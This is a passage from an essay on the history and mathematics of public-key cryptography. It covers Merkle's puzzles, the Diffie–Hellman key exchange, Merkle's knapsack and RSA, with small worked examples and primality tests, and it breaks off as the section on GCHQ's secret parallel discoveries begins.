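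A trapdoor one-way function makes this possible. Suppose everyone can compute such a function f, but only Alice knows the trapdoor that lets her invert it. The challenger sends her a value y and asks for an x such that f(x) = y. Anyone can check her answer by computing f(x), but nobody else could have found it. If y is a message rather than a random challenge, x is her signature on it. Bob can show x to a judge, who applies f and recovers the message, but he can't forge her signature on a different message because he can't invert f.

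The same function also solves the key distribution problem. Alice can publish f in a directory, so Bob can use it without having met her. He applies f to a message and sends her the result, which only she can invert. The message can be a key for an ordinary cipher. A million users would need a million published functions and a million trapdoors that their owners never share, instead of 500 billion shared keys.

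Diffie had this idea in May 1975. He told his wife when she came home from work, then walked down the hill to Hellman's house and took about 45 minutes to persuade him that it made sense. Diffie had no example of such a function.

Diffie had met the idea before. Weber (2002), in *Enabling Crypto*, a sociologist's study of the discovery, dates the episode to 1974. Diffie was explaining one-way functions to a friend, Bill Mann, who misunderstood and described what cryptographers now call a trapdoor one-way function. Diffie wrote it down, but the people present thought such a function would be very hard to build and were not sure what use it would have, so they forgot about it. Diffie found the note years later. He recognised the idea's value in 1975, when the problems of signatures and keys led him back to it.

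### Merkle's puzzles

Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, arrived at the key distribution problem independently in the autumn of 1974. He imagined that an enemy had learned everything stored in a computer and its connected terminal, but had then lost access to both. He asked whether the two machines could agree on a new key while the enemy listened to the line.

In *The development of Public Key Cryptography*, Merkle recalls that he first tried to prove this impossible. The proof is easy if either machine behaves predictably, because an enemy who knows how it started and hears all the traffic can work out everything it will do. But the proof fails if both machines can generate random numbers, so he began looking for a method.

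He described his first one in *Project Proposal* (1974), written for a course on computer security. The two machines guess keywords at random, apply a one-way function to their guesses and compare the results until they find a match. If there are 100 million possible keywords and each machine makes 10,000 guesses, there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one match, and a few more guesses make a match very likely. At a thousand guesses a second, this takes roughly ten seconds. The enemy sees only the outputs of the one-way function, so he has to try up to 100 million keywords, which takes about a day at the same speed.

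Merkle soon replaced the guessing with puzzles, which require much less memory. Diffie's version of the method works like this:

1. Alice makes a million puzzles. Each contains a different random key of 64 binary digits, followed by 32 zeros. She encrypts each puzzle with a deliberately weak cipher whose own keys have only 20 binary digits, so that there are about a million of them. She sends all the puzzles to Bob, which takes about a minute on a line that carries 1.544 million digits a second.
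2. Bob picks one puzzle at random and tries the weak cipher's keys until the 32 zeros appear. He needs about half a million tries on average. At 10,000 a second, this takes him a little under a minute.
3. Bob uses the 64-digit key from his puzzle to encrypt a standard test message, which he sends to Alice. She tries her million keys on it until one works, which takes about another minute. They now share a key.

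An eavesdropper sees all of this but doesn't know which puzzle Bob chose. On average she has to solve half a million puzzles, with half a million tries for each. At Bob's speed this takes 25 million seconds, or about nine and a half months, which Diffie rounds up to a year. By then the key may no longer matter, for example if Alice and Bob needed it only to confirm each other's identity at the start of a conversation.

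Merkle had shown that two people can agree on a key in public, which seems impossible, without using number theory. His puzzles work with any ordinary cipher.

But his method gives the users only a modest advantage. If Alice and Bob each do n units of work, the eavesdropper has to do about n^2, and Alice has to transmit n puzzles. Diffie and Hellman calculated that if Alice sends no more than a million bits, the eavesdropper's work is only about 10,000 times the users', which they considered too little for most purposes. According to the blog post *A Matter of Agreement* (2016), Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2008 that no version of the puzzles can force the eavesdropper to do more than about n^2 work, if the one-way function is treated as a black box that returns random-looking outputs. To get a much larger advantage, cryptographers needed a function with internal structure that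 the users could exploit, and they later found one in number theory.

### The early rejections

Lance Hoffman, who taught the security course, required each student to propose two projects. He preferred Merkle's other proposal, on data compression, although Merkle admitted in writing that it did not thrill him. A blog post, *First Public Key Paper*, transcribes Hoffman's handwritten comment that Merkle's description of the first project was "muddled terribly".

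Merkle then wrote a simpler version, in which he said he believed two people could communicate securely over an insecure line without a prior arrangement, though it might seem obvious that they couldn't. He left out the method, so Hoffman had no support for a claim that looked impossible. Hoffman showed little interest, and Merkle dropped the course. Merkle recalls on his website that Robert Fabry, another member of the Berkeley faculty, read a draft and told him to publish it and "win fame and fortune".

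In August 1975 Merkle submitted a paper to Communications of the ACM, a leading computing journal. The referee, whom the journal described as an experienced cryptography expert, wrote that the paper was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". The referee also warned that sending key information in the clear is extremely dangerous, although Merkle's method hides the keys inside puzzles. Graham (1975), the editor, rejected the paper and complained that it cited no earlier literature, but none existed.

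Graham's better objection was that an enemy could set many code-breakers to work at once. In Diffie's example, an eavesdropper with a million machines could give each of them one puzzle and have the key in under two minutes. Because she would have to pay for the machines, the puzzles might still deter a thief, but they would not stop a government.

Merkle kept revising and resubmitting his paper. In Merkle (2002), *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, which includes a 1995 interview, he recalls that later reviewers first called the paper unclear and then said the idea was so simple that he should shorten it. The journal published it in April 1978, after Diffie and Hellman had made the subject familiar.

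Even Diffie thought at first that Merkle's problem was insoluble. He heard about it from Peter Blatman, a student who knew both men, and convinced Blatman too. But the conversation made Diffie think about the problem again, and he later said that Merkle had played "a very critical role". In February 1976 Merkle saw a draft by Diffie and Hellman and wrote to Hellman. Diffie recalls that Merkle had separated key distribution from signatures, which made key distribution a potentially simpler problem. Hellman solved it by another method that May, and he has since argued for calling the result Diffie–Hellman–Merkle key exchange.

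Most of Hellman's colleagues also discouraged him. They told him he was crazy to work on cryptography, because the NSA had spent enormous sums on it for decades and he could hardly hope to find anything new. If he did, they said, the government would classify it. Hellman wrote in 2002 that these objections were wiser than he had been willing to admit. His colleagues were right that a secret agency might get there first, since James Ellis at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already had a version of Diffie's idea. They also had some reason to worry about the government. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* describes a letter from a man named Meyer warning that Hellman's publisher and authors in the field might face prosecution under laws on arms trafficking and atomic secrets. But their advice to stay out of the field was poor, because a business that wanted to protect its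 messages could not use whatever the agencies knew.

### The specification

"New Directions in Cryptography" appeared in November 1976. It contained Hellman's key exchange, but its more ambitious proposal was what Diffie and Hellman called a public key cryptosystem. Each user has a public procedure E for encrypting and a secret procedure D for decrypting. Diffie and Hellman set out four requirements:

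- D reverses E.
- Both are easy to carry out.
- For almost every key, it is infeasible to work out D, or any easy substitute for it, from E.
- It is easy to generate matching pairs of E and D.

The last two requirements are hard to meet together, since the user must be able to produce D along with E while nobody else can derive D from E. Diffie and Hellman illustrated the difficulty with a system that they admitted was useless. The message is a list of n binary digits, and E multiplies it by a matrix, an n × n table of digits. D multiplies the result by the inverse matrix. The user can build both matrices together from simple steps. Encrypting takes about n^2 operations, but an eavesdropper can calculate the inverse in about n^3, so her work is at most n times the user's. To make her work a million times the user's, the matrix would need a million rows and columns.

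They also suggested a compiler that would translate an easily understood encryption program into one too confusing for anyone to work out how to reverse. Merkle had suggested something similar in his 1974 course proposal, as "Method 2", which would turn an ordinary cipher into an apparently one-way cipher through many small steps. The user would give out the one-way version and keep the original. This was close to a public key cryptosystem, and he wrote it down some months before Diffie's idea of May 1975. But he stressed that it only appeared feasible, and he did not propose using it for signatures.

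For signatures alone, Diffie and Hellman had a partial solution from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, which needs a one-way function f but no trapdoor. For each binary digit of a future message, Alice chooses two secret random numbers, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. She applies f to each number and gives Bob the results. To sign the message, she reveals the number that stands for each digit, and Bob checks it with f. He can't change a digit, because he doesn't know the other number. Signing makes a message about a hundred times longer, though Diffie and Hellman described a way to shorten the signatures on long messages. Like the puzzles, the method requires no number theory.

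So in 1976 there were partial solutions to both problems, but nobody had published a function that met all four requirements. Diffie and Hellman wrote that the problem was "still largely open". J. S. Joel wrote in a notice for Mathematical Reviews that they had proposed a couple of techniques but "the reviewer was unconvinced" (reproduced in Stein 2001, *Some Quotes*). His doubt was fair for the matrices and the compiler, but not for the key exchange, which was practical. Joel seems to have confused the two proposals, because he described the key exchange as a system with separate keys for encrypting and decrypting.

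He also missed the value of the four requirements. A mathematician who knew nothing about radar or contracts could now test a function against them. Nobody could prove that a function met the third, but failed candidates such as the matrices were easy to rule out. Diffie and Hellman also explained why, in the third requirement, finding D need only be infeasible. E determines D, so someone with unlimited computing time could always find D by searching.

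### Why they worked on it

Hellman expected businesses to want cryptography within five to ten years, so he and Diffie aimed their work at that practical need, and their paper begins with the needs of commercial networks. Widespread use took about twice as long as he had expected.

Diffie's motives were more mixed. Furger asked him whether cryptography had been an intellectual game or a real commitment, and he replied that he couldn't distinguish the two. He had always worked on what interested him. He also distrusted central authority, and when the government proposed DES in 1975, he suspected that its designers might have kept a secret way of breaking it. Weber argues that this political suspicion was the final trigger for the trapdoor idea. The dates are consistent with that claim, but Weber relies on an interview given seventeen years after the event. In his 1988 account of the discovery,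 Diffie traced the idea to radar and passwords and did not mention DES.

Weber found no political motive in Merkle, who told him that he had stared at the ceiling and thought the problem looked interesting. Merkle said this two decades later, but his 1974 proposal supports it. The questions he planned to investigate included "Is this method really worth anything? To who?" He also planned a manual for potential users. But he seems to have chosen the problem mainly out of curiosity, even though it was a practical one in computer security.

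## How Diffie–Hellman and RSA use the old theorems

Diffie and Hellman had three candidates for a one-way function. John Gill suggested raising a fixed number to a power modulo a prime. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested multiplying two primes. Diffie recalls Knuth pointing out that the product is exceedingly hard to factor, even for someone who knows it has only two prime factors. Diffie's own candidate used the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers on a list that add up to a given total.

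None of the three functions had a trapdoor. Yet by April 1977 cryptographers had used Gill's function to agree on keys in public, and had built trapdoor systems from the other two. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper discusses exponentiation and knapsacks but not factoring. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, who based RSA on factoring, therefore seem to have thought of using it without Knuth's hint.

### From Gill's function to the key exchange

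In the notes for a conference talk, Hellman (1999), in *The Evolution of Public Key Cryptography*, set out the steps that led him from Gill's function to the key exchange. The function is Y = g^X mod p, where p is a prime, g is a primitive root of p, and "mod p" means the remainder on division by p. Gill's suggestion treats g and p as fixed and X as the only input. Hellman tried using g as an input too, and asked how hard it is to find each of the three numbers from the other two:

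- Given g and X, it is easy to find Y by raising g to the power X.
- Given X and Y, it is easy to find g, as long as X shares no factor with p − 1.
- Given g and Y, it is hard to find X, because X is the discrete logarithm.

A good cipher has the same pattern. Anyone with the key can easily encrypt and decrypt, but an eavesdropper who has both a message and its encrypted form can't work out the key. So Hellman and his graduate student Stephen Pohlig made a cipher in which g is the message, X is the key and Y is the encrypted message.

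The Pohlig–Hellman cipher works because of Fermat's little theorem. Suppose p is 31, the message is 2 and the key is 7. 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 31, so the encrypted message is 4. To decrypt it, the receiver needs the inverse of 7 modulo 30. Euclid's algorithm gives 13, which is the inverse because 7 × 13 = 91 = 3 × 30 + 1. The receiver then raises 4 to the 13th power, which leaves the same remainder as 2^91 when divided by 31. By Fermat's theorem, 2^30 leaves a remainder of 1, so 2^91 leaves the same remainder as 2^1, and the receiver gets back 2. The two users have to keep the key secret, because anyone who knows 7 and 31 can calculate 13.

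Hellman then supposed that each user publishes a Y and keeps the matching X secret. If Alice's secret is a and Bob's is b, she publishes A = g^a and he publishes B = g^b. Alice needs to combine a with B into a key that Bob can also get by combining b with A. Hellman's notes list three attempts, the third followed by three exclamation marks. Multiplying a by B fails because Bob's product, b × A, is generally a different number. Raising a to the power B fails for the same reason. In the third attempt, Alice raises B to the power a and gets (g^b)^a = g^(ab), and Bob raises A to the power b and gets (g^a)^b, which is the same number.

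Diffie had tried to make digital signatures from tables of exponentials, and when that failed, he and Hellman kept discussing exponentials. Early one morning in May 1976, while Diffie was at the artificial intelligence laboratory writing their paper, Hellman phoned and explained the key exchange. Diffie recalls realising that he had been close to the same idea for some time.

### The Diffie–Hellman protocol

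The numbers in this example are far too small to be safe, but the steps are the real ones:

1. Alice and Bob agree in public on a prime p and a primitive root g. Here p = 23 and g = 5.
2. Alice picks a random secret, a = 6, and sends Bob A = 5^6 mod 23, which is 8.
3. Bob picks a random secret, b = 15, and sends Alice B = 5^15 mod 23, which is 19.
4. Alice raises Bob's number to her secret power. 19^6 mod 23 is 2.
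5. Bob raises Alice's number to his secret power. 8^15 mod 23 is also 2.

They now share the number 2, which they can use as the key to an ordinary cipher.

In step 3, Bob finds by repeated squaring that 5^2, 5^4 and 5^8 leave remainders of 2, 4 and 16. Since 15 = 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, he multiplies 16 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 640, which leaves a remainder of 19.

Alice and Bob have both calculated 5^90, since 6 × 15 = 90. Fermat's theorem gives a quick check. 5^22 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23, and 90 = 4 × 22 + 2, so 5^90 leaves the same remainder as 5^2 = 25, which is 2. The protocol needs only the rule that (g^a)^b = (g^b)^a and the ability to take remainders at any stage. The primitive root is there for security. If Alice and Bob used 5 with the prime 31, for which 5 is not a primitive root, an eavesdropper could guess their key in at most three tries.

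An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 and wants the key, 2. Multiplying 8 by 19 doesn't give her the key, because it adds the two secrets, giving 5^21 = 14, and the key depends on their product. Diffie and Hellman saw no way to get the key except by finding one of the secrets, which means taking a discrete logarithm. That is easy modulo 23, where she can list all 22 powers. For a prime of 200 binary digits, they calculated that Alice and Bob need at most 400 multiplications for each power, while the best method they knew for the logarithm takes about 2^100 operations, or 10^30. They assumed that this method was close to the best possible, but much faster methods exist, and users later had to choose longer primes.

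Even the old method needed a carefully chosen prime, because Pohlig and Hellman found a shortcut that works when p − 1 has only small prime factors. Suppose p = 31 and g = 3, and the eavesdropper wants the X for which 3^X leaves 17 on division by 31. Since 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, she raises 17 to the powers 30/2, 30/3 and 30/5. The first result is 30, which is congruent to −1, and so is 3^15, so X must be odd. The other two results, 25 and 8, show in the same way that X leaves 1 on division by 3 and 2 on division by 5. Finding X from these remainders is the kind of problem that appears in the *Sunzi Suanjing*, and the answer is 7.

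For the 137-digit prime 25 × 2^448 + 1, the shortcut makes taking a logarithm only about 450 times as much work as raising to a power, so that prime is useless for key exchange. If p − 1 has a very large prime factor, as it does for a safe prime, the shortcut saves almost no work. Roland Silver had discovered the shortcut some years earlier but had not published it.

### Who is at the other end

Hellman has a way of explaining the idea without mathematics. In the Computer History Museum's *Martin Hellman* (2011), an interview, he describes a strongbox that can take two locks. Alice puts a message in the box, locks it and gives it to a dishonest messenger. Bob can't open it, but he adds his own lock and sends it back. Alice can then remove her lock and send the box again, and this time only Bob's lock is on it. The messenger has carried the box three times without being able to open it. The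 trick works because the locks can come off in either order, just as Alice and Bob can apply their exponents in either order. (It matches two people using the Pohlig–Hellman cipher more closely than it matches the key exchange, which takes one number in each direction and carries no message.)

The strongbox also shows how the exchange can fail. The messenger could skip Bob, add a lock of his own and take the box back to Alice. She assumes the second lock is Bob's and removes hers, so the messenger can remove his own and open the box.

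An impostor who controls the line can do the same to the key exchange without computing any discrete logarithms. Suppose he picks the secret 3 and sends 5^3 mod 23, which is 10, to both Alice and Bob, each of whom thinks it came from the other. Alice computes 10^6 mod 23 and gets 6, and the impostor gets the same number from 8^3 mod 23. Bob computes 10^15 mod 23 and gets 5, which the impostor gets from 19^3 mod 23. The impostor now shares one key with Alice and another with Bob, so he can decrypt whatever Alice sends, read it, encrypt it again with Bob's key and pass it on.

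Diffie and Hellman's remedy was a public directory. Each user appears once in person to prove who they are, then places a number in the directory next to their name and address. Users therefore do not send each other A and B when they want to talk. Anyone may read the directory, but it must be impossible to alter.

*A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, the 1978 article by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman that introduced RSA, proposed that the directory sign every entry it sends out. Users would receive the directory's public key when they joined, so they could check the signatures. Loren Kohnfelder, an MIT undergraduate, turned the signed entry into a certificate that users can keep and show to one another. All of these methods still require each user to establish an identity once, by some trustworthy means, but nobody has to deliver a secret key to every possible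 correspondent.

### Merkle's knapsack

The key exchange did not solve the signature problem. Alice's secret exponent lets her compute keys she shares with other people, but it is not a trapdoor because it does not help her invert Gill's function. Diffie and Hellman's four requirements therefore remained unmet.

Later in 1976 Merkle built a trapdoor into the knapsack problem. In a small example Diffie gives, Alice starts with a secret list in which each number is larger than the sum of those before it: 171, 197, 459, 1191, 2410. Lists like this make the problem easy. A total of 3798 must include 2410, because the other four numbers add up to only 2018. That leaves 1388, which must include 1191, and the remaining 197 is on the list. Writing 1 for each number used and 0 for each left out gives 01011.

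To disguise the list, Alice multiplies each number by 2,550 and takes the remainder modulo 8,443. This gives 5457, 4213, 5316, 6013 and 7439, which she publishes. (In practice she would also shuffle them.) To send her the message 01011, Bob adds the second, fourth and fifth numbers and sends 17,665. Alice multiplies this by the inverse of 2,550, which she can find with Euclid's algorithm. The result modulo 8,443 is 3,798, and she solves the easy problem for that total. An eavesdropper who knows only the published list seems to face the hard problem. Real lists would contain a hundred numbers or more.

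Knapsacks looked attractive because complexity theorists had shown that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But Diffie and Hellman had warned that this result concerns the worst cases and does not show that any particular list is hard. In 1982 Shamir found a way to strip the disguise from Merkle's lists. Encryption based on factoring lasted much longer, although no comparable theoretical result supported it.

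### The search at MIT

Copies of Diffie and Hellman's paper reached MIT in the autumn of 1976. Rivest was in the department of electrical engineering and computer science, and Shamir and Adleman were in the mathematics department, but all three had offices in the Laboratory for Computer Science. They later wrote that the paper "motivated our research", because it described the idea of a public-key cryptosystem but gave no practical example. The National Science Foundation and the US Navy's research office supported their work.

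Rivest, Shamir and Adleman spent several months looking for a workable system. Rivest (2026) recalls in his lecture slides, *On the growth of cryptography*, that he and Shamir proposed many methods and Adleman broke most of them. Some of the discarded methods were based on knapsacks. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Early Days of RSA*, Rivest says that at times they thought the problem was impossible. On a ski trip in February 1977, Shamir thought he had solved it on the way down a slope, but by the bottom he had forgotten the solution.

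They kept returning to number theory because a public-key system seemed to need some algebraic structure. One idea that came close used a function f that scrambles messages but returns every message to its original form after P applications. If t + u = P, the sender encrypts by applying f t times, and the receiver decrypts by applying it u more times. The trapdoor is P, which only the receiver knows.

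The difficulty was finding a suitable f. For example, multiplying by a fixed number modulo n moves messages around in cycles, but an eavesdropper can undo the multiplication with Euclid's algorithm without completing the cycle.

Another useful idea was the permutation polynomial, a polynomial whose values rearrange the remainders. Cubing modulo 5, for example, turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 into 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. An article on the use of such polynomials in cryptography appeared in January 1977, and Rivest and his colleagues later cited it for a technical detail.

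The discovery came in April, after a Passover seder at the home of a student, Anni Bruss. Rivest's slides list the ingredients as Manischewitz wine, permutation polynomials and factoring. Passover began that year on the evening of 2 April, and the published article gives 4 April as the date the journal received it, so Rivest and his coauthors either wrote it up very fast or had already drafted much of it. MIT issued the work as a technical memo the same month, so Diffie's account, written eleven years later, is slightly wrong in dating the discovery to May.

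Most readers learned of RSA from *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years* (Gardner, 1977), a column in the August issue of Scientific American. Martin Gardner usually planned his columns months ahead, but the RSA memo impressed him so much that he wrote this one at once. He offered readers copies of the memo, and the MIT group mailed about 4,000.

### How RSA works

In RSA, Alice makes a pair of keys, one public and one private. This example, from Diffie, again uses very small numbers:

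1. Alice chooses two different primes at random and keeps them secret. Here they are p = 17 and q = 31.
2. She multiplies them to get the modulus, n = 17 × 31 = 527.
3. She computes Euler's totient, φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1) = 16 × 30 = 480.
4. She chooses a public exponent e that shares no factor with φ(n). Here e = 7.
5. She uses Euclid's algorithm to find the private exponent d, the inverse of e modulo φ(n). Here d = 343, because 7 × 343 = 2,401 = 5 × 480 + 1.
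6. She publishes n and e, and keeps d secret.

To send Alice a message, Bob turns it into a number M smaller than n, or into several such numbers if the message is long. He then computes C = M^e mod n. If M = 2, then C = 2^7 = 128. Alice decrypts by computing C^d mod n. She squares 128 repeatedly, taking the remainder modulo 527 each time. Since 343 = 256 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, she then multiplies the remainders for those six exponents: 35 × 256 × 35 × 101 × 47 × 128. The product is 2 modulo 527, which is M.

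The example would not be secure even if factoring 527 were hard. Because 2^7 is only 128, Bob's calculation never has to reduce the result modulo 527, and an eavesdropper can take the ordinary seventh root of 128. Rivest and colleagues prevented this by requiring e to be at least as large as the logarithm of n to base 2, which is about 9 for this modulus. Their example uses n = 2,773 and e = 17 to encrypt "ITS ALL GREEK TO ME" two letters at a time. The first pair, "IT", is written as 920 and encrypted as 948.

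RSA also solves the signature problem. To sign the number 2, Alice computes 2^343 mod 527, which is 349. Anyone can raise 349 to the public power 7 and recover 2, but producing 349 seems to require d. Encryption and signing use the same two operations in opposite orders, which works because e × d = d × e.

In 1977 a fast computer needed a few seconds to encrypt a 200-digit number with RSA, and critics soon pointed out that RSA was about a thousand times slower than DES. Rivest and colleagues had already suggested using RSA only to send a key for an ordinary cipher, and this became the main way people used it for encryption.

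### Why decryption works

Alice chose d so that e × d = kφ(n) + 1 for some whole number k. When she raises C to the power d, she gets

C^d ≡ M^(ed) ≡ (M^φ(n))^k × M (mod n).

By Euler's theorem, M^φ(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n if M and n share no factor other than 1. The first part of the product therefore also leaves remainder 1, so the product reduces to M.

This proof does not cover messages that are multiples of p or q. For n = 527 there are 47 of them, counting 0, or about one in eleven. With primes of a hundred digits, Bob would almost never choose one by chance, but RSA works for them too. The proof that covers them, which Richard Schroeppel helped to improve, treats the two primes separately. If p does not divide M, Fermat's theorem says that M^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p). Since p − 1 divides φ(n), it follows that M^(ed) ≡ M (mod p). If p does divide M, both sides are 0 modulo p.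 The same holds for q, so M^(ed) − M is divisible by both primes and therefore by n.

Modulo 31 alone, RSA becomes the Pohlig–Hellman cipher. Dividing 128 by 31 leaves 4, and dividing the exponent 343 by 30 leaves 13, so Alice's calculation becomes 4^13, as in the earlier example. In general, the only difference between the two systems is that RSA has a composite modulus. Hellman told The Peterman Post that he and Pohlig had realised they could use a composite modulus, but that "we didn't have public-key cryptography then".

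His memory may be right, but they submitted their article in June 1976, a year after Diffie had the idea of public-key cryptography. When it appeared in 1978, they credited the step to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The change from a prime to a composite modulus is also mathematically tiny, and its value is hard to see unless one is looking for a public-key system. With a prime modulus, everyone knows p − 1 and can calculate d from e, but with a composite modulus it seems that only someone who knows the factors can do so, and this provides the trapdoor.

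### Finding large primes

Rivest and colleagues recommended 100-digit primes. The prime number theorem implies that Alice should expect to try about 115 random odd numbers of that size before she finds a prime. RSA depends on the fact that recognising a prime is much easier than factoring a composite number.

The quick test based on Fermat's little theorem is not reliable enough, because some composite numbers pass it. 341 passes with base 2, and numbers such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 pass with every base that shares no factor with them. In the 1970s mathematicians and computer scientists found tests without this weakness. Rivest and colleagues chose the one that Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen published in March 1977, a month before the RSA memo.

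The Solovay–Strassen test compares two ways of determining whether a given number a is congruent to a square modulo w, the number being tested. Euler showed that if w is an odd prime that does not divide a, then dividing a^((w−1)/2) by w leaves remainder 1 when a is congruent to a square, and w − 1, or equivalently −1, when it is not. For example, the nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so 2^3 = 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, while 3^3 = 27 leaves 6.

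The other way uses the law of quadratic reciprocity, which Gauss proved and Hardy especially admired. The law gives the answer for a prime w in a series of steps much like Euclid's algorithm, without calculating large powers. In 1837 Carl Jacobi extended the calculation to every odd w. The result, called the Jacobi symbol, is 1 or −1 whenever a and w share no factor.

If w is prime, the two calculations always agree. If w is composite, the Jacobi symbol no longer reliably shows whether a is a square, and for at least half the possible values of a, either the calculations disagree or a shares a factor with w. Alice therefore tests w with a hundred random values of a. If w passes every time, it is almost certainly prime, because a composite number has at most one chance in 2^100 of doing so. With a = 2, the test shows that 341 is composite, since 2^170 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by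 341 but the Jacobi symbol is −1.

The Miller–Rabin test, which later became the usual choice, is simpler. It relies on Euclid's result that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. Suppose w is prime and x^2 leaves remainder 1 on division by w. Then w divides x^2 − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), so it divides either x − 1 or x + 1, and x leaves remainder 1 or w − 1. If x^2 leaves remainder 1 but x leaves any other remainder, w is composite.

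The Miller–Rabin test checks whether an odd number w is composite by looking for a number other than 1 and w − 1 whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by w. No prime w has such a number between 1 and w − 1. The test divides w − 1 by 2 until the result is odd, raises a chosen number a to that power, and then squares repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by w. For w = 341, w − 1 is 340 = 4 × 85. With a = 2, 2^85 leaves remainder 32, and squaring 32 gives remainder 1. Since 32 is neither 1 nor 340, 341 is composite. For any odd composite w, at most a quarter of the possible values of a fail to show that it is composite.

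Gary Miller presented his version in May 1975, the same month Diffie thought of the trapdoor. It involved no chance, because Miller showed that checking a limited range of values is enough if an extension of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Hardy's own research field came closest to RSA here, since the hypothesis concerns the zeros of functions like the one he had studied. Nobody had proved the extended hypothesis, but Michael Rabin removed the need for it by choosing the values at random.

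In these tests, mathematicians used old theorems in a new way, accepting a tiny chance of error and proving how small it was. In Solovay and Strassen's proof, the values of a that share no factor with a composite number w but fail to show that it is composite form a subgroup, a set closed under multiplication. A subgroup that leaves out any member of the full group can contain at most half of it.

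RSA could probably have worked without the new tests. Very few large composite numbers pass even Fermat's test, and Rivest and colleagues pointed out that if Alice used one by mistake, she would probably notice that decryption failed. The new tests let her bound the risk of this mistake in advance.

### How old each part was

The table sets out the main results that each step uses.

| Step | Result it uses | Date | Age in 1977 |
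|---|---|---|---|
| Finding d from e (RSA) | Euclid's algorithm | about 300 BC | about 2,300 years |
| Computing large powers (both systems) | Repeated squaring | about 200 BC, in India | about 2,200 years |
| Decrypting modulo p and q separately (RSA) | Chinese remainder theorem | general method 1247 | 730 years |
| Recovering the message (RSA) | Fermat's little theorem; Euler's theorem | 1640; 1763 | 337 and 214 years |
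| Choosing g (Diffie–Hellman) | Every prime has a primitive root | 1801 | 176 years |
| Estimating the search for a prime (both) | Prime number theorem | 1896 | 81 years |
| Recognising a prime (both) | Quadratic reciprocity; Jacobi symbol | 1801; 1837 | 176 and 140 years |
| Recognising a prime with a known risk of error (both) | Solovay–Strassen and Miller–Rabin tests | 1975–1977 | up to 2 years |

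By the 1970s, most of the number theory that the cryptographers needed was in textbooks available to any computer scientist, some of it already in the form of algorithms. For the theorems of Fermat and Euler, the prime number theorem and the Jacobi symbol, Rivest and colleagues cite a single introductory textbook by Ivan Niven and Herbert Zuckerman. For fast exponentiation and Euclid's algorithm, they cite Knuth's textbook on computer programming, which Diffie and Hellman had also used.

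### What nobody has proved

The theorems guarantee that Alice and Bob get the same key and that RSA decryption recovers the message, but not that an eavesdropper will fail.

Nobody has proved that factoring or finding discrete logarithms is hard, and there is good reason to expect such a proof to be difficult. Anyone can quickly check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, and a proposed discrete logarithm by raising to a power. Complexity theorists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP, and the class of problems that can be solved quickly P. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that breaking any cipher with fast encryption and decryption is a problem in NP. So proving that no fast method can break even one such cipher would also prove that P and NP are different, which they already called one of the great open questions of complexity theory.

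Rivest and colleagues offered a history of failed attempts instead of a proof. IBM had spent seventeen person-years trying to break DES, they wrote, whereas famous mathematicians had worked on factoring for three hundred years. The fastest method they knew would have taken 3.8 billion years to factor a 200-digit number at a million operations a second. But this history was weaker evidence than it sounds, because Fermat and Legendre had no computers and no reason to attack 200-digit numbers. Rivest later said in his Turing lecture that the difficulty of factoring was "not well studied then".

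Even a proof that these problems are hard would not prove the systems secure, because an eavesdropper might break the systems without solving the problems. To break Diffie–Hellman, she needs g^(ab), which she might be able to compute from g^a and g^b without finding a or b. Diffie and Hellman saw no way to do this but could not rule it out. Twelve years later, Diffie described it as a major open question whether computing g^(ab) is as hard as finding a or b.

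Rivest and colleagues showed that some ways of attacking RSA are no easier than factoring n. For example, anyone who finds φ(n) can use it to factor n. If n = 527 and φ(n) = 480, the sum of the two primes is 527 − 480 + 1 = 48. The square of their difference is 48^2 − 4 × 527 = 196, so the difference is 14, and the primes are 31 and 17.

Finding d is no easier than factoring n, because ed − 1 is a multiple of φ(n), and Miller had shown how to factor n from any such multiple. In the example, ed − 1 is 2,400. When divided by 527, 2^2400, 2^1200 and 2^600 all leave a remainder of 1, but 2^300 leaves 373. So 373 is a square root of 1 modulo 527 other than 1 or 526, and 373 − 1 = 372 shares the factor 31 with 527.

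The eavesdropper could try to recover the message without d, by looking for the number whose eth power leaves remainder C when divided by n. There might be a way to find it that reveals nothing about the factors of n. Rivest and colleagues conjectured that any general method of breaking RSA would yield a fast way to factor, but could not prove it. In his 2003 Turing lecture, Rivest still listed the difficulty of taking eth roots as a separate assumption, the "RSA assumption".

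In 1978 Rabin found a variant of RSA that is provably as hard to break as factoring n. The sender squares the message modulo n, so an eavesdropper has to find square roots modulo n, and anyone who can do that can factor n. For example, 2 and 219 both have the square 4 modulo 527. Someone who squares 2, asks for a square root of the result and gets 219 can subtract 2 from 219 to get 217, which shares the factor 31 with 527.

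Diffie called this equivalence "a two-edged sword". An attacker who can get Alice to decrypt numbers he chooses can use her answers in the same way, and after a few tries he will have her primes.

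## The same inventions made in secret at GCHQ

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found RSA in April 1977, but a mathematician at GCHQ had written down almost the same system in November 1973. One of his colleagues found the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997, and neither group knew of the other's work when it made its discoveries. The British work is therefore a second case of cryptographers starting from the key distribution problem and ending up with the theorems of Euclid and Fermat.

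### Ellis and the armed forces' keys

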